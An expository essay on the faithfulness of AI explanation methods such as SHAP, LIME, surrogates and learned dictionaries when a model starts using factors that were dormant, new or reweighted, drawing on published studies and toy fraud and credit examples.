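# Whether explanations of an AI model stay faithful when the model starts to use new factors

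## What a faithful explanation is, and how a factor becomes newly relevant

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms people understand, why an AI model produced a given output. Banks, payment companies, hospitals and courts use models too complicated for anyone to understand by inspecting them, and the people affected want reasons. Sometimes the law requires an organisation to give them. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an applicant to disclose the specific reasons (Li, 2026, *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*).

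Engineers usually fit an explanation to a model using the cases they have at the time. If the company later retrains the model, buys a new data source, or starts serving a different kind of customer, a factor that never affected decisions may begin to affect them, while the explanation still lists the old reasons. Researchers use terms like "fidelity" and "faithfulness" loosely enough to obscure this problem, so this section defines them first.

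### What an explanation consists of

Explaining a decision requires an underlying model, a vocabulary and a rule. The underlying model is the AI model that makes the decisions. The vocabulary is the set of terms that reasons can use, whether people supply the terms or an algorithm learns them. The rule takes a particular decision and returns reasons for it from that vocabulary. The vocabulary and the rule together make up the explanation system. A factor is anything in the input, or computed from it, that would change the underlying model's output if it changed. In a model that decides on loans, income can be a factor, and so can the ratio of debt to income, even if the application form doesn't ask for it.

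Choosing the terms for an explanation is hard. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) gives the example of image recognition. The model takes in pixels, but a list of pixels is no use to a person, so the explanation has to use coarser terms, which leave something out. The residual is the part of the model's output that those terms do not account for.

Five kinds of explanation matter for what follows, and they differ mainly in where the vocabulary comes from.

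Feature attribution gives each input field a score for its contribution to the output. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a vector of these scores, one per field. SHAP, probably the best-known method, uses a calculation from game theory. It averages how much the output changes when a field's value becomes known, over all the orders in which the fields could become known. Shortcuts in the computation can make these scores wrong. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) cites a finding that TreeSHAP, a fast version for tree-based models, can assign a non-zero score to a field with no influence.

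A surrogate is a simpler model that engineers fit to imitate the underlying model and then use as an explanation of it. LIME, as Weld describes it, fits a surrogate around a single case. It generates variations on the case, runs the underlying model on each, gives the closer variations more weight, and fits a simple model, often a linear formula, to the results. The developer has to supply the formula's terms beforehand.

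Named concepts for a bird classifier might include "hooked beak" or "white belly". Some methods search a trained network for units that correspond to such concepts. In a stricter design, the classifier first computes the concepts, then uses only them to classify the bird.

With learned internal features, an algorithm first finds recurring patterns in a network's internal activity, and people then try to name them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which represents the activity at some point in the network as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder does something similar for a layer's computation.

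Finally, a language model can write its own explanation of why it gave an answer. The explanation can use any word in the language, so it never lacks a term for a new factor, but it isn't guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer.

### Agreement, faithfulness, stability and plausibility

People most often judge a surrogate by its output agreement, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the underlying model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, call this fidelity and define it as

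$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\ell(E(x),B(x))\big]$$

where $B$ is the underlying model, $E$ is the surrogate, and $\ell$ can be as simple as 0 when the two outputs match and 1 when they differ. The average runs over $p$, the distribution of cases. If different cases arrive, the number can change although neither $B$ nor $E$ has.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that the reasons it gives are the factors that drive the model's output. An intervention test checks this by changing one factor, holding the rest fixed, and comparing the model's response with what the explanation predicts.

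A surrogate can match all of a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model decides. Suppose a toy fraud model flags every card payment from a device the customer has not used before, and ignores everything else. In last year's data, every payment from a new device came from abroad, and every payment from a familiar device came from home. An engineer fits a surrogate to this data and gets the rule "flag if the payment comes from abroad", which agrees with the model on 100 percent of the payments. If the origin of a flagged payment is changed to domestic and the device is still new, the model still flags it, but the surrogate predicts no flag. The surrogate therefore gives the wrong reason for every decision in the data.

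The explanation is also stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone reruns it or changes a case slightly. And it is plausible, meaning that people believe it, because fraud investigators already distrust foreign payments.

Sengupta and colleagues measure the average change $\Delta$ in an explanation under small disturbances (noise in the input, duplicated features, minor model updates, mild shifts in the data) and score reliability as $1/(1+\Delta)$, so an explanation that never changes gets a perfect 1. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) points out that, under an earlier stability measure, a system that returned the same explanation for every case would also be perfectly stable, however wrong the explanation was. Sengupta and colleagues say that their index complements faithfulness and does not replace it. Newly relevant factors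 call for a stronger warning, because a faithful explanation has to change when the model starts using a new factor, and a high stability score may be a sign that it hasn't. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sensibly recommends seeking robustness only subject to a faithfulness constraint.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation can make people trust a model more than they would if they saw how it works. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail classifier that used race and gender, then generated an explanation that omitted both and included features people expect, such as earlier failures to appear in court. In their study, experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation than if they saw the classifier itself. An explanation can omit race and still reproduce the classifier's outputs because other features carry much of the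 same information. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, think that showing a judge a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The risk is greater with language models because, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), developers train them in a way that favours convincing explanations over faithful ones.

An explanation can also be implausible but faithful. Weld discusses a pneumonia risk model, which learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. No physician would find that medically plausible, but it correctly described what the model did.

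Researchers disagree about what an explanation must capture to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg want it to represent the model's reasoning process accurately, and two programs can respond identically to every input while computing their answers differently. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects on these grounds that existing tests of language models look only at outputs, so they measure whether the outputs are consistent with one another rather than how the model produced them. The same objection applies to intervention tests, and it is a good one if the aim is to learn what happens inside the network. But a refused borrower or a regulator mostly wants to know which facts about the case affected the decision, so a test for them should measure how the output depends on the input. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought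 Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) likewise prefers systematic intervention to anyone's impression of the text. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary by task and model.

Some authors use "faithfulness" in a different sense, which causes confusion. Li uses it to mean how closely an explanation matches the true relationships in the data. In that sense, the asthma explanation would be unfaithful, because the model was wrong about asthma.

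An intervention test has two halves, and *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) scores both. The necessity half tests whether the output changes when someone disturbs the features the explanation lists as relevant, and the sufficiency half tests whether the output stays the same when someone disturbs the others. Only the sufficiency half can catch a missing factor, since a factor the explanation omits is by definition among the others. Any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging how faithful a method is for a given task or in a given region of the input space. Judging by region is the useful approach here, because an explanation can be faithful for last year's customers and unfaithful for this year's.

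### Three routes to a newly relevant factor

The first route is an input shift, where the inputs change but the model stays the same. An input shift can activate a dormant factor, one that the model would respond to but that has not varied in the cases so far. Suppose a payments model raises the risk score whenever the currency is not sterling, and the company has only handled sterling. No surrogate fitted to those cases will contain a term for currency. If the company then opens an office in Dublin and starts handling euros, currency will drive decisions even though the model's weights have not changed.

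An explanation method can stay faithful when the reasons for a model's outputs change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example with the fixed model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. At first $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2; later the two ranges swap. The outputs have the same distribution before and after, so monitoring them alone would miss the change, but the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ trade places. The attributions are right both times because the method computes them afresh for each case. Tools that people fit once and then reuse, including surrogates, concept lists and learned dictionaries, can become unfaithful after such a change.

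*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured how much faithfulness two kinds of learned dictionary, sparse autoencoders and transcoders, lose on new text, using two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. Faithfulness fell least when the text was simply from a later time, and more when it came from a different domain or was adversarial. The paper's upper bound on the loss depends on how far the statistics of the new data are from those of the old data, not on the dictionary's size, so a larger dictionary fitted to the old data has no better guarantee.

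*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measures input shifts in a public dataset of card transactions. Ozechi trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60 percent of the data and split the rest into four consecutive periods. Depending on the period, 54 to 70 percent of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution from the training data. To test the explanations of the unchanged detector, Ozechi replaced the five top-ranked features of each transaction with their typical training values and measured how much the anomaly score changed. The change was 9.1 percent smaller in the last period than in the first, and Ozechi concludes that the explanations became less faithful.

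That conclusion is somewhat premature. Over the same periods, the detector's importance scores spread over more features (an effective count of 222, up from 206), so the top five would account for less of the score even if the ranking were perfectly accurate. The test also checks only whether the listed factors are necessary, so it cannot show whether an unlisted factor had begun to matter.

The second way a factor can become newly relevant is through a new input field. The fraud team starts recording how fast the customer types and retrains the model with the extra column. Both the model and the data have changed, although the customers may be the same people. Feature attribution can include typing speed if someone reruns it on the new model, because its terms are the model's input fields. A surrogate or concept list with fixed terms has no term for typing speed, so it can only leave that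 field's influence in the residual or attribute it to another term.

New fields also disturb the old ones. In the pneumonia case, the likely reason for the odd result was that asthma patients received prompt and aggressive treatment, which no field recorded. Weld suggests adding a field for whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist, and expects that after retraining the model would treat asthma by itself as raising the risk. So one new column could reverse the meaning of an existing reason. (This is a prediction; Weld does not report anyone running it.)

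On the third route, a model update gives an existing input new weight. The vocabulary already has a term for that input, and the incoming data may not have changed, but the rule that connects decisions to terms is out of date. Li's simulation suggests how easily this could happen. Li generated credit scores from a fixed formula with four inputs, trained several types of model that all reached low error, and computed SHAP values for each. The formula makes credit utilisation slightly more important than delinquencies (25 against 24), but the SHAP values for a convolutional network reversed that order (22.6 against 25.4). Replacing one accurate model with another can therefore change the ranking of reasons with no warning in the accuracy figures. Li counts these differences as a weakness of single explanations. On the definition used above, however, each set of SHAP values may be perfectly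 faithful to its own model, and the values differ because the models do.

| What happens | Underlying model | Data | Weak point in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input shift wakes a dormant factor | Same | Different cases arrive | No past case showed the factor at work |
| A new input field arrives | Different | Extra column | The vocabulary has no term for it |
| An update reweights an old input | Different | Possibly the same | The term exists, but its weight is out of date |
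| Concept drift, with the model left alone | Same | Outcomes relate to inputs differently | None; the decisions get worse |

### Why concept drift is a different problem

Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each true outcome given the inputs. Input shift is a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of the inputs. If fraudsters learn to use their victims' own phones, a new device stops being a good sign of fraud. The toy fraud model will still flag new devices, so its decisions will be worse. But "new device" will still be the true reason for each flag, so the explanation will be as faithful as before.

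Ozechi writes that one would expect the features that explain a model's outputs to change under concept drift. This holds only after someone retrains the model, which usually happens in practice. Concept drift then brings the same problems as any other model update.

Experiments support the distinction between a model being right and its explanation being correct. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) degraded image classifiers step by step and found that a standard fidelity score for their explanations, averaged over 10,000 test images, did not respond even to severe damage. A fidelity score should behave this way. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that evaluations of faithfulness should not depend on whether the model's answers are correct, because people need explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its successes.

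*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a model's accuracy and a surrogate's agreement with the model can each fall without the other. Eshbaugh trained a neural network on California house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of incomes, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. He measured agreement as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. In the top tenth of incomes, the network's error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, but agreement stayed at about 0.65. In the bottom tenth, the error hardly changed (0.548), but agreement fell to 0.289. Strictly, this is input shift and not concept drift, because these incomes were outside the network's training range. Even so, a team monitoring only accuracy would have raised the alarm at the top end, where the surrogate matched the network as well as before, and missed the drop in agreement at the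 bottom end.

### Hard cases

A new combination of old factors can act like a new factor. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs and the formula $f = a + c + 3ac$, and no past case had both inputs equal to 1. The surrogate $a + c$ then matches the model on every past case. In the first case where both are 1, the model gives 5 and the surrogate gives 2, leaving a residual of 3. SHAP, measured from a baseline where both inputs are 0, splits the extra 3 evenly and gives each input a score of 2.5. These scores add up to 5, so there is no residual, but they don't show that the two inputs acted together. Setting $c$ back to 0 does show this, because the output drops by 4 rather than 2.5.

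So the combination counts as a factor, because it is computed from the input and changing it alters the output by more than changing its parts separately does. The vocabulary then needs a way to express "both at once". The pneumonia model had such terms, including one for age together with cancer, which assigned higher risk to younger cancer patients. Allowing combinations greatly increases the number of candidates. Ozechi's 376 features make 70,500 pairs, before counting triples, and an explanation can include only the few whose joint effect is large.

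Faithfulness is harder to judge when a factor closely tracks one that the explanation names. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so a surrogate could reproduce the model's outputs fairly well with a rule about race. A defendant could then be told that the prediction depends on race, even though race is not an input to the model. That explanation is unfaithful by the intervention test, however strong the correlation, as long as real people exist in whom the two factors differ. If two factors can never differ, as with a temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, treating them as one loses nothing. Most cases in lending fall between these extremes, and an explanation that omits one factor can wrongly attribute its effect to another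 that correlates with it.

Prompt treatment caused the pattern in the asthma model's data, but it was not a factor in the model. The model had no field for treatment, so changing a patient's treatment without changing the record could not have changed the output. Treatment would become a factor once somebody added that field.

A factor can be the absence of information. Suppose a model raises the risk score for any payment without a phone number, and every past customer gave one. "No phone number" is a dormant factor like any other, since it is computable from the record and the output depends on it. But it is easy to miss. A vocabulary that people compile from the contents of past records will have no term for a missing phone number. A common family of tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg call erasure, can also miss it, because these tests delete the parts of the input that the explanation rates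 as important and check whether the decision changes. A blank field has nothing to delete, so the tester has to add a phone number and see whether the score falls.

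## Why agreement on past cases does not carry over to new ones

In the toy fraud example, the rule "flag if the payment comes from abroad" matched the model on every past payment and gave the wrong reason every time. The example is contrived, so it is fair to ask whether real surrogates are likely to go wrong in the same way. The argument that they are runs as follows:

1. A surrogate is simpler than the underlying model.
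2. Engineers choose the surrogate that best matches the model on past cases.
3. In past cases, some factors never vary, or vary only in step with others.
4. So many surrogates match the model about equally well on past cases, and they give different answers once those factors vary.

If this is right, no one can tell from high output agreement which of these surrogates gives the model's actual reasons. The argument is mostly sound, but it depends less on simplicity than one might expect, and engineers can avoid some of the problem by running the model on hypothetical cases.

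### Simplicity guarantees an error somewhere

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. Rao measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. The core of the proof is that an explanation that matched the model on every input would be the same function, so it would have the same shortest program and couldn't be simpler.

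Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend this kind of result to systems with partly random outputs, such as language models. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that

$$\text{(how badly the model predicts)} + \text{(length of a completely faithful explanation)} \;\ge\; \text{(complexity of the task)}$$

Suzuki and Wang measure the complexity of a task by how much information it takes, on average, to specify the right output once the input is known. On a complex task, a completely faithful explanation of a model that predicts well must therefore be very long, too long for people to read or remember. They recommend giving up on complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

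Both results are about the function a model computes, and a large model may compute a simple function. For example, if a network with a million weights has learned only to flag new devices, then "flags new devices" is an exact explanation of what it does.

Neither result identifies the cases where the errors occur. Rao distinguishes expected error, the average over some distribution of cases, from worst-case error, the largest error on any input. The payments model, for example, raises the risk score for any currency other than sterling. A surrogate with no currency term is simpler than this model and has zero expected error over sterling payments. All its error is on payments in other currencies, which the company hasn't handled yet. Rao also shows that an explanation of one region can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model and still be accurate in that region.

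A surrogate can also fail when it is no simpler than the model it explains. The rule about foreign payments is as simple as the toy model whose outputs it gets wrong. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) give a similar case in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*. The model uses the sign of one input, and the surrogate uses the sign of another input that is perfectly correlated with it. If the two inputs become independent, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, agreement between the surrogate and the model drops from 100 to 50 percent.

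### Engineers can ask about cases that never happened

The usual way to fit a surrogate, as Lakkaraju and colleagues describe it, is to take a family of models simple enough to read, such as linear formulas, and choose the one whose outputs best match the AI model's on past cases. This method therefore doesn't test whether the surrogate is right about anything those cases leave out.

Some methods, such as LIME, also fit their surrogate to invented variations on a case. MUSE, which summarises a whole model as a set of rules, relies entirely on past cases. In the experiments described below, its agreement with the model fell more on new populations than LIME's did.

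Nothing forces an engineer to stop at past cases. A bank can't find out whether an applicant it never met would have repaid a loan. But an engineer who wants to explain the bank's model can invent an applicant, run the model and read off the answer. In the fraud example, one invented payment that is domestic and comes from a new device is enough to rule out "abroad" as the reason. Choosing the surrogate by its fit to past cases is therefore a habit that engineers can break, though they then have to decide which cases to invent. (Auditors who sample cases face the same decision.)

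### What past cases leave out

In past cases, a factor may have stayed constant, like the currency, or always changed together with another factor, as the new device did with the foreign origin. Past cases also can't cover every combination of factors. Twenty yes-or-no fields can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so a record of 100,000 payments covers less than a tenth of the combinations. With thirty fields, it covers less than a hundredth of one percent.

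If the model adds up a separate effect for each of the twenty fields, 21 well-chosen cases are enough to determine its output for every combination. But if the effect of one field depends on the others, as in the formula $a + c + 3ac$ from the previous section, the tested cases may not reveal something important about how the model treats a missing combination.

Past cases leave larger gaps when the inputs are text. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 200,000 strings of brackets. Almost all new strings drawn from the same distribution had an arrangement of opening and closing brackets that did not occur in the training set.

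### Many surrogates fit the same record

Suppose a fraud model's score is $10n$, where $n$ is 1 for a new device and 0 otherwise. Let $h$ be 1 for a payment from abroad, and suppose $n = h$ in every past payment. Then every surrogate of the form

$$10\,\big[a h + (1-a)\,n\big]$$

matches the model exactly on the past data, whatever the number $a$. For a domestic payment from a new device, the model gives 10 and the surrogate gives $10(1-a)$. That is 10 if $a = 0$, 5 if $a = 0.5$ and 0 if $a = 1$. More data of the same kind won't help, because each new payment fits every value of $a$ equally well. An engineer who picks $a = 1$ because foreign payments sound suspicious is relying on a guess about the model.

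The same problem arises with a factor that was constant in past cases. Let $e$ be 1 for a payment in euros and 0 otherwise. If every past payment was in sterling, engineers could add a term $ce$ to the surrogate with any value of $c$ without changing its fit. In practice they leave the term out, which amounts to setting $c = 0$ and claiming that the currency has no effect.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, measured how far well-fitting surrogates can disagree. They studied theft, in which someone sends inputs to a company's model and trains a copy on the answers, much as an engineer does when fitting a surrogate. They made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off small parts of it. In predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, the variants mostly agreed with the original model on over 85 percent of people.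 Even with very little switched off, the researchers could find a variant that contradicted the reference copy for 8 to 10 percent of people. In predicting whether a person had moved house in the past year, that figure was close to zero.

This supports the argument, but only to a limited extent. Two copies that each match the original on 91 percent of people can disagree with each other on up to 18 percent, so we should expect some disagreement between imperfect copies. The experiment also doesn't show that the variants differ because of factors that didn't vary in the thief's inputs.

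Interpretability researchers face the same ambiguity. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses two readings of how a translation system handles gender, one in which it uses gender directly and one in which it uses a person's profession as a proxy. Researchers can reproduce both readings from the evidence, and can decide between them only by testing their different predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

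### How much a shift can cost

The paper by Li that the previous section drew on for its credit-score simulation also contains a theorem about explanations under an input shift. It compares a reference model $f_W$, which Li calls the ground-truth model, with $f_E$, the model that an explanation implies. $L(f, P)$ is the average loss of $f$ over a distribution of cases $P$. The theorem makes three assumptions:

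- The loss on any case lies between 0 and some number $B$.
- On past cases, the average losses of $f_E$ and $f_W$ differ by at most a small number $\varepsilon_0$.
- There is a region $A$ of the inputs where the average loss of $f_E$ exceeds that of $f_W$ by at least $\delta$.

Now move a share $\lambda$ of the weight into the region, so that the new distribution is

$$\tilde{P} = (1-\lambda)\,P + \lambda\, P(\cdot \mid A)$$

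Li proves that

$$L(f_E, \tilde{P}) - L(f_W, \tilde{P}) \;\ge\; \lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

while the reference model's own loss changes by at most $\lambda B$. To see why, note that the new excess loss is a weighted average. A share $1-\lambda$ of it comes from the old mix of cases, where the excess is at least $-\varepsilon_0$, and a share $\lambda$ comes from the region, where it is at least $\delta$.

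Suppose the excess loss in the region is 0.5 and the past gap is 0.01. Then moving a fraction $\lambda = (0.10 + 0.01)/0.5 = 0.22$ of the weight into the region is enough to guarantee an excess loss of 0.10.

Li's loss compares predictions with true outcomes, but the theorem also applies to output agreement if the underlying model's outputs replace the true outcomes. The reference loss is then zero, and the surrogate's loss is the share of cases where it disagrees with the model. If a surrogate agreed with the model on 99 percent of past cases but disagrees with it on half the cases in the region, then after the shift it disagrees on $0.78 \times 0.01 + 0.22 \times 0.5$, or about 12 percent of cases, so agreement falls from 99 to 88 percent. The region can have held at most 2 percent of past cases, because a larger share would have put disagreement on past cases above 1 percent.

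Li calls the needed shift small or modest. That seems to understate it here, because a region that held at most one case in fifty now holds nearly a quarter of them. If the surrogate were wrong on every case in the region, moving 11 percent of the weight would be enough. A company that opens a foreign office could easily have a shift this large, but one whose customers change slowly might not.

The theorem as stated covers factors that were rare in the past but not factors that were absent. $P(\cdot \mid A)$ is the distribution of past cases within the region, so it is undefined if there were no euro payments. But the proof still works if the new cases come from any distribution on which the explanation's excess loss is at least $\delta$, even if no such cases occurred before.

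More seriously, Li assumes that the bad region exists. Rao's result guarantees that a simpler explanation differs from the model somewhere, but the difference could be tiny, in which case no shift would do much damage. Someone has to measure $\delta$ for the particular model and surrogate.

Li proposes collecting many explanations that fit well and combining them. The combined explanation is still a single function, so the theorem applies to it too. If every explanation omits the currency, the combination will as well. The collection is more useful for identifying uncertain cases, because where its explanations give different answers, the past data did not determine which is right.

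### Brackets and code

Friedman and colleagues found such regions in trained networks. They used a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, but with only two layers. It had to predict the closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, correctly nested up to ten deep, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The network reached perfect accuracy on familiar bracket structures, nearly perfect accuracy on unseen structures, and about 75 percent on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

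Researchers often simplify the internal numbers of a network like this before interpreting it. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention, the step that sets how much each earlier symbol contributes to a prediction. This step represents each symbol with 32 numbers. Using 1,000 training strings, they found the directions in which these numbers varied most and discarded the rest. With only four directions left, the simplified network still made the same prediction as the original almost 100 percent of the time on familiar structures. On unseen structures, their predictions clearly diverged. The original handled those strings almost perfectly, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated it.

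The errors suggest why the agreement did not carry over. When it erred on unseen structures, the simplified network tended to choose a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. It seems to have tracked whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost precision about the exact depth, which could be good enough for easy strings.

The familiar strings were easy. None was longer than 30 symbols, and they were much shorter than typical training strings. When Friedman and colleagues tested new strings drawn from the training distribution, the results were almost the same as for long strings with unseen structures. So the near-perfect agreement came from an unusually easy test set, and the experiment is a less clean demonstration of input shift than it first appears. But it gives even more reason not to rely on past agreement, because the simplification failed on new cases of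 the same kind as the old ones.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues replaced the network's attention, which spreads its weight over several symbols, with a "one-hot" version that puts all the weight on the highest-scoring symbol. Building this version requires no data. It was faithful on every test set except the deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate than the original network, so using it to predict the network's accuracy on those strings would have given too high an estimate.

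They then trained four-layer networks to predict the next character in Java functions, and simplified one attention component at a time. The simplified and original networks agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on these words to 75 percent in Java and to as low as 61 percent in one of the other languages. That component seems to copy earlier words, and apparently needs the dimensions removed by the simplification to do so in languages outside the training data.

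Not every shift caused a gap. Java functions with deeper nesting than in training produced no discernible gap, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. In another test, the networks translated commands such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. There was no gap for a verb the networks had seen only on its own, and a small gap for longer sequences.

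Friedman and colleagues think the gaps might shrink if the data used for simplifying included the unfamiliar cases. But they note that a simplification would still discard a feature that matters a great deal for new inputs if that feature accounted for little of the variation in the network's internal numbers. They caution that their networks were small and that they simplified only one component at a time.

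Later work has found similar problems. In the tests on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B described in the previous section, learned dictionaries lost faithfulness on new text. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites cases where researchers suppressed a behaviour by disabling part of a network, but the circuit they had identified proved brittle when the inputs shifted.

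*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence. It describes models trained on bracket strings that two rules classify perfectly. One rule checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and the other checks that the brackets nest properly. The rules disagree on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but don't nest, and past outputs can't show which rule a model will apply to them. The model's internal structure often indicates the rule, because models with a certain kind of attention component usually applied the nesting rule. In one setting, however, disabling components left the behaviour on new strings unchanged, so the structure can be a useful sign of the rule without implementing it.

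*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested a way to predict whether a language model's answers will be correct, across five tasks. The method identifies internal features that causally contribute to answers on familiar inputs, then checks whether the same mechanism is at work on new ones. These features predicted correctness better than non-causal features did, especially after the inputs shifted. This is good evidence that a model's internal features provide information that its past outputs don't. But predicting whether an answer will be correct is easier than identifying which factors produced it.

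Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose testing explanations with controlled shifts that keep the supposed mechanism intact and break the competing shortcuts. For the toy fraud model, that would mean trying new devices at home and familiar devices abroad. They also warn that common measures of faithfulness can mislead on unfamiliar inputs, which is a reason to include a random explanation for comparison.

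### Fitting a surrogate for the worst case

If surrogates fail because engineers fit them to one distribution, an obvious reply is to fit them to many. Lakkaraju and colleagues do this with a method called ROPE (RObust Post hoc Explanations). Let $p_\delta$ be the distribution of past cases after adding the same change $\delta$ to each one. (This $\delta$ is a list of changes to the input fields, and has nothing to do with the $\delta$ in Li's theorem.) ROPE looks for the surrogate whose loss is lowest under the worst change in a set $\Delta$:

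$$\hat{E} = \arg\min_{E \in \mathcal{E}} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\delta}\big[\ell(E(x), B(x))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the family of readable models to choose from, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the definition of output agreement. This is hard to compute, so ROPE minimises an upper bound, in which each case gets its own worst change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\, B(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

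The set $\Delta$ contains changes that are small both in total and in each field. For linear surrogates, the algorithm repeatedly finds an approximately worst change and adjusts the formula to reduce the loss for that change. For sets of rules, it tries a sample of changes, so it can miss the worst one.

This works well on the toy fraud example. Suppose $\Delta$ includes changing the device alone, and a past domestic payment from a familiar device is changed to come from a new one. The model flags the changed payment, but the rule "flag if abroad" doesn't. Changing the device also makes this rule disagree with the model on every other past payment, so its worst-case loss is as high as possible. The rule "flag if the device is new" has a loss of zero.

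Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove a result relevant to intervention tests. Suppose the outputs are numbers and the worst-case loss above is at most $\epsilon$. If someone changes a single field by an amount that $\Delta$ allows, the surrogate's predicted response differs from the model's actual response by at most $2\epsilon$ on average. Ordinary output agreement does not guarantee this bound.

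ROPE was tested on data about 31,000 defendants released on bail, 19,000 school students and 22,000 patients. Each dataset came from two places, such as two states or two counties. Explanations of a five-layer neural network were fitted using data from one place, then tested in both places to measure how closely their outputs agreed with the network's.

| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
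| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic formula | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The versions of ROPE lost 0 to 7 percent of their original agreement with the network, compared with 12 to 23 percent for the other methods. These percentages make some versions look better than they are. The single logistic formula lost nothing on the school data, but it agreed with the network on only 57 percent of students to begin with. The version with several rule sets had the highest agreement in both places on all three datasets, but still disagreed with the network on 22 to 29 percent of cases in the new place.

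The comparison is also somewhat unfair to LIME and SHAP. People normally run these methods afresh for each case, but Lakkaraju and colleagues kept a few explanations from the first location and applied the nearest one to each new case. The results show how faithful explanations stay when people reuse them, but they are weaker evidence about how LIME and SHAP perform when rerun for every decision.

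Agreement can be high even when the reasons are wrong, so another of their experiments is more informative. They used simple, readable models so that they knew the true reasons, and fitted the explanations to data from the other place. For a logistic formula trained on the bail data, the distance between the true weights and the recovered ones was about 2.7 for ROPE, 4.3 for SHAP and 4.4 for LIME. For a set of rules, ROPE's best version recovered about 16 of the features the model used, and MUSE recovered about 12. So ROPE gets closer to the right reasons, at least when the underlying model is simple enough for a surrogate to match.

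### What the set of shifts leaves out

Someone has to choose $\Delta$ before fitting the surrogate. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that people often don't know in advance which shifts will matter, so they allow small changes to any field. This helps with some dormant factors. If the payment record has a currency field that has always contained "sterling", ROPE can change it, detect that the model's output changes, and include the currency in the surrogate. None of the experiments tested this, because the shifts were ordinary differences between two places.

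Making the set very large can make the explanation less accurate on existing cases. In the earlier example, $f = a + c + 3ac$, the surrogate $a + c$ was wrong only on the missing combination, by 3. The linear formula with the smallest worst-case error over all four combinations is $-0.75 + 2.5a + 2.5c$, which is wrong by 0.75 on every one of them. It protects the engineer against a case that may never occur, but makes the explanation of every existing case slightly wrong. Adding the term $ac$ would avoid this, but someone has to think of it. More generally, enlarging $\Delta$ can never reduce the worst-case loss. If the set grows to include every possible input, then by Rao's theorem no simpler surrogate can bring the loss to zero.

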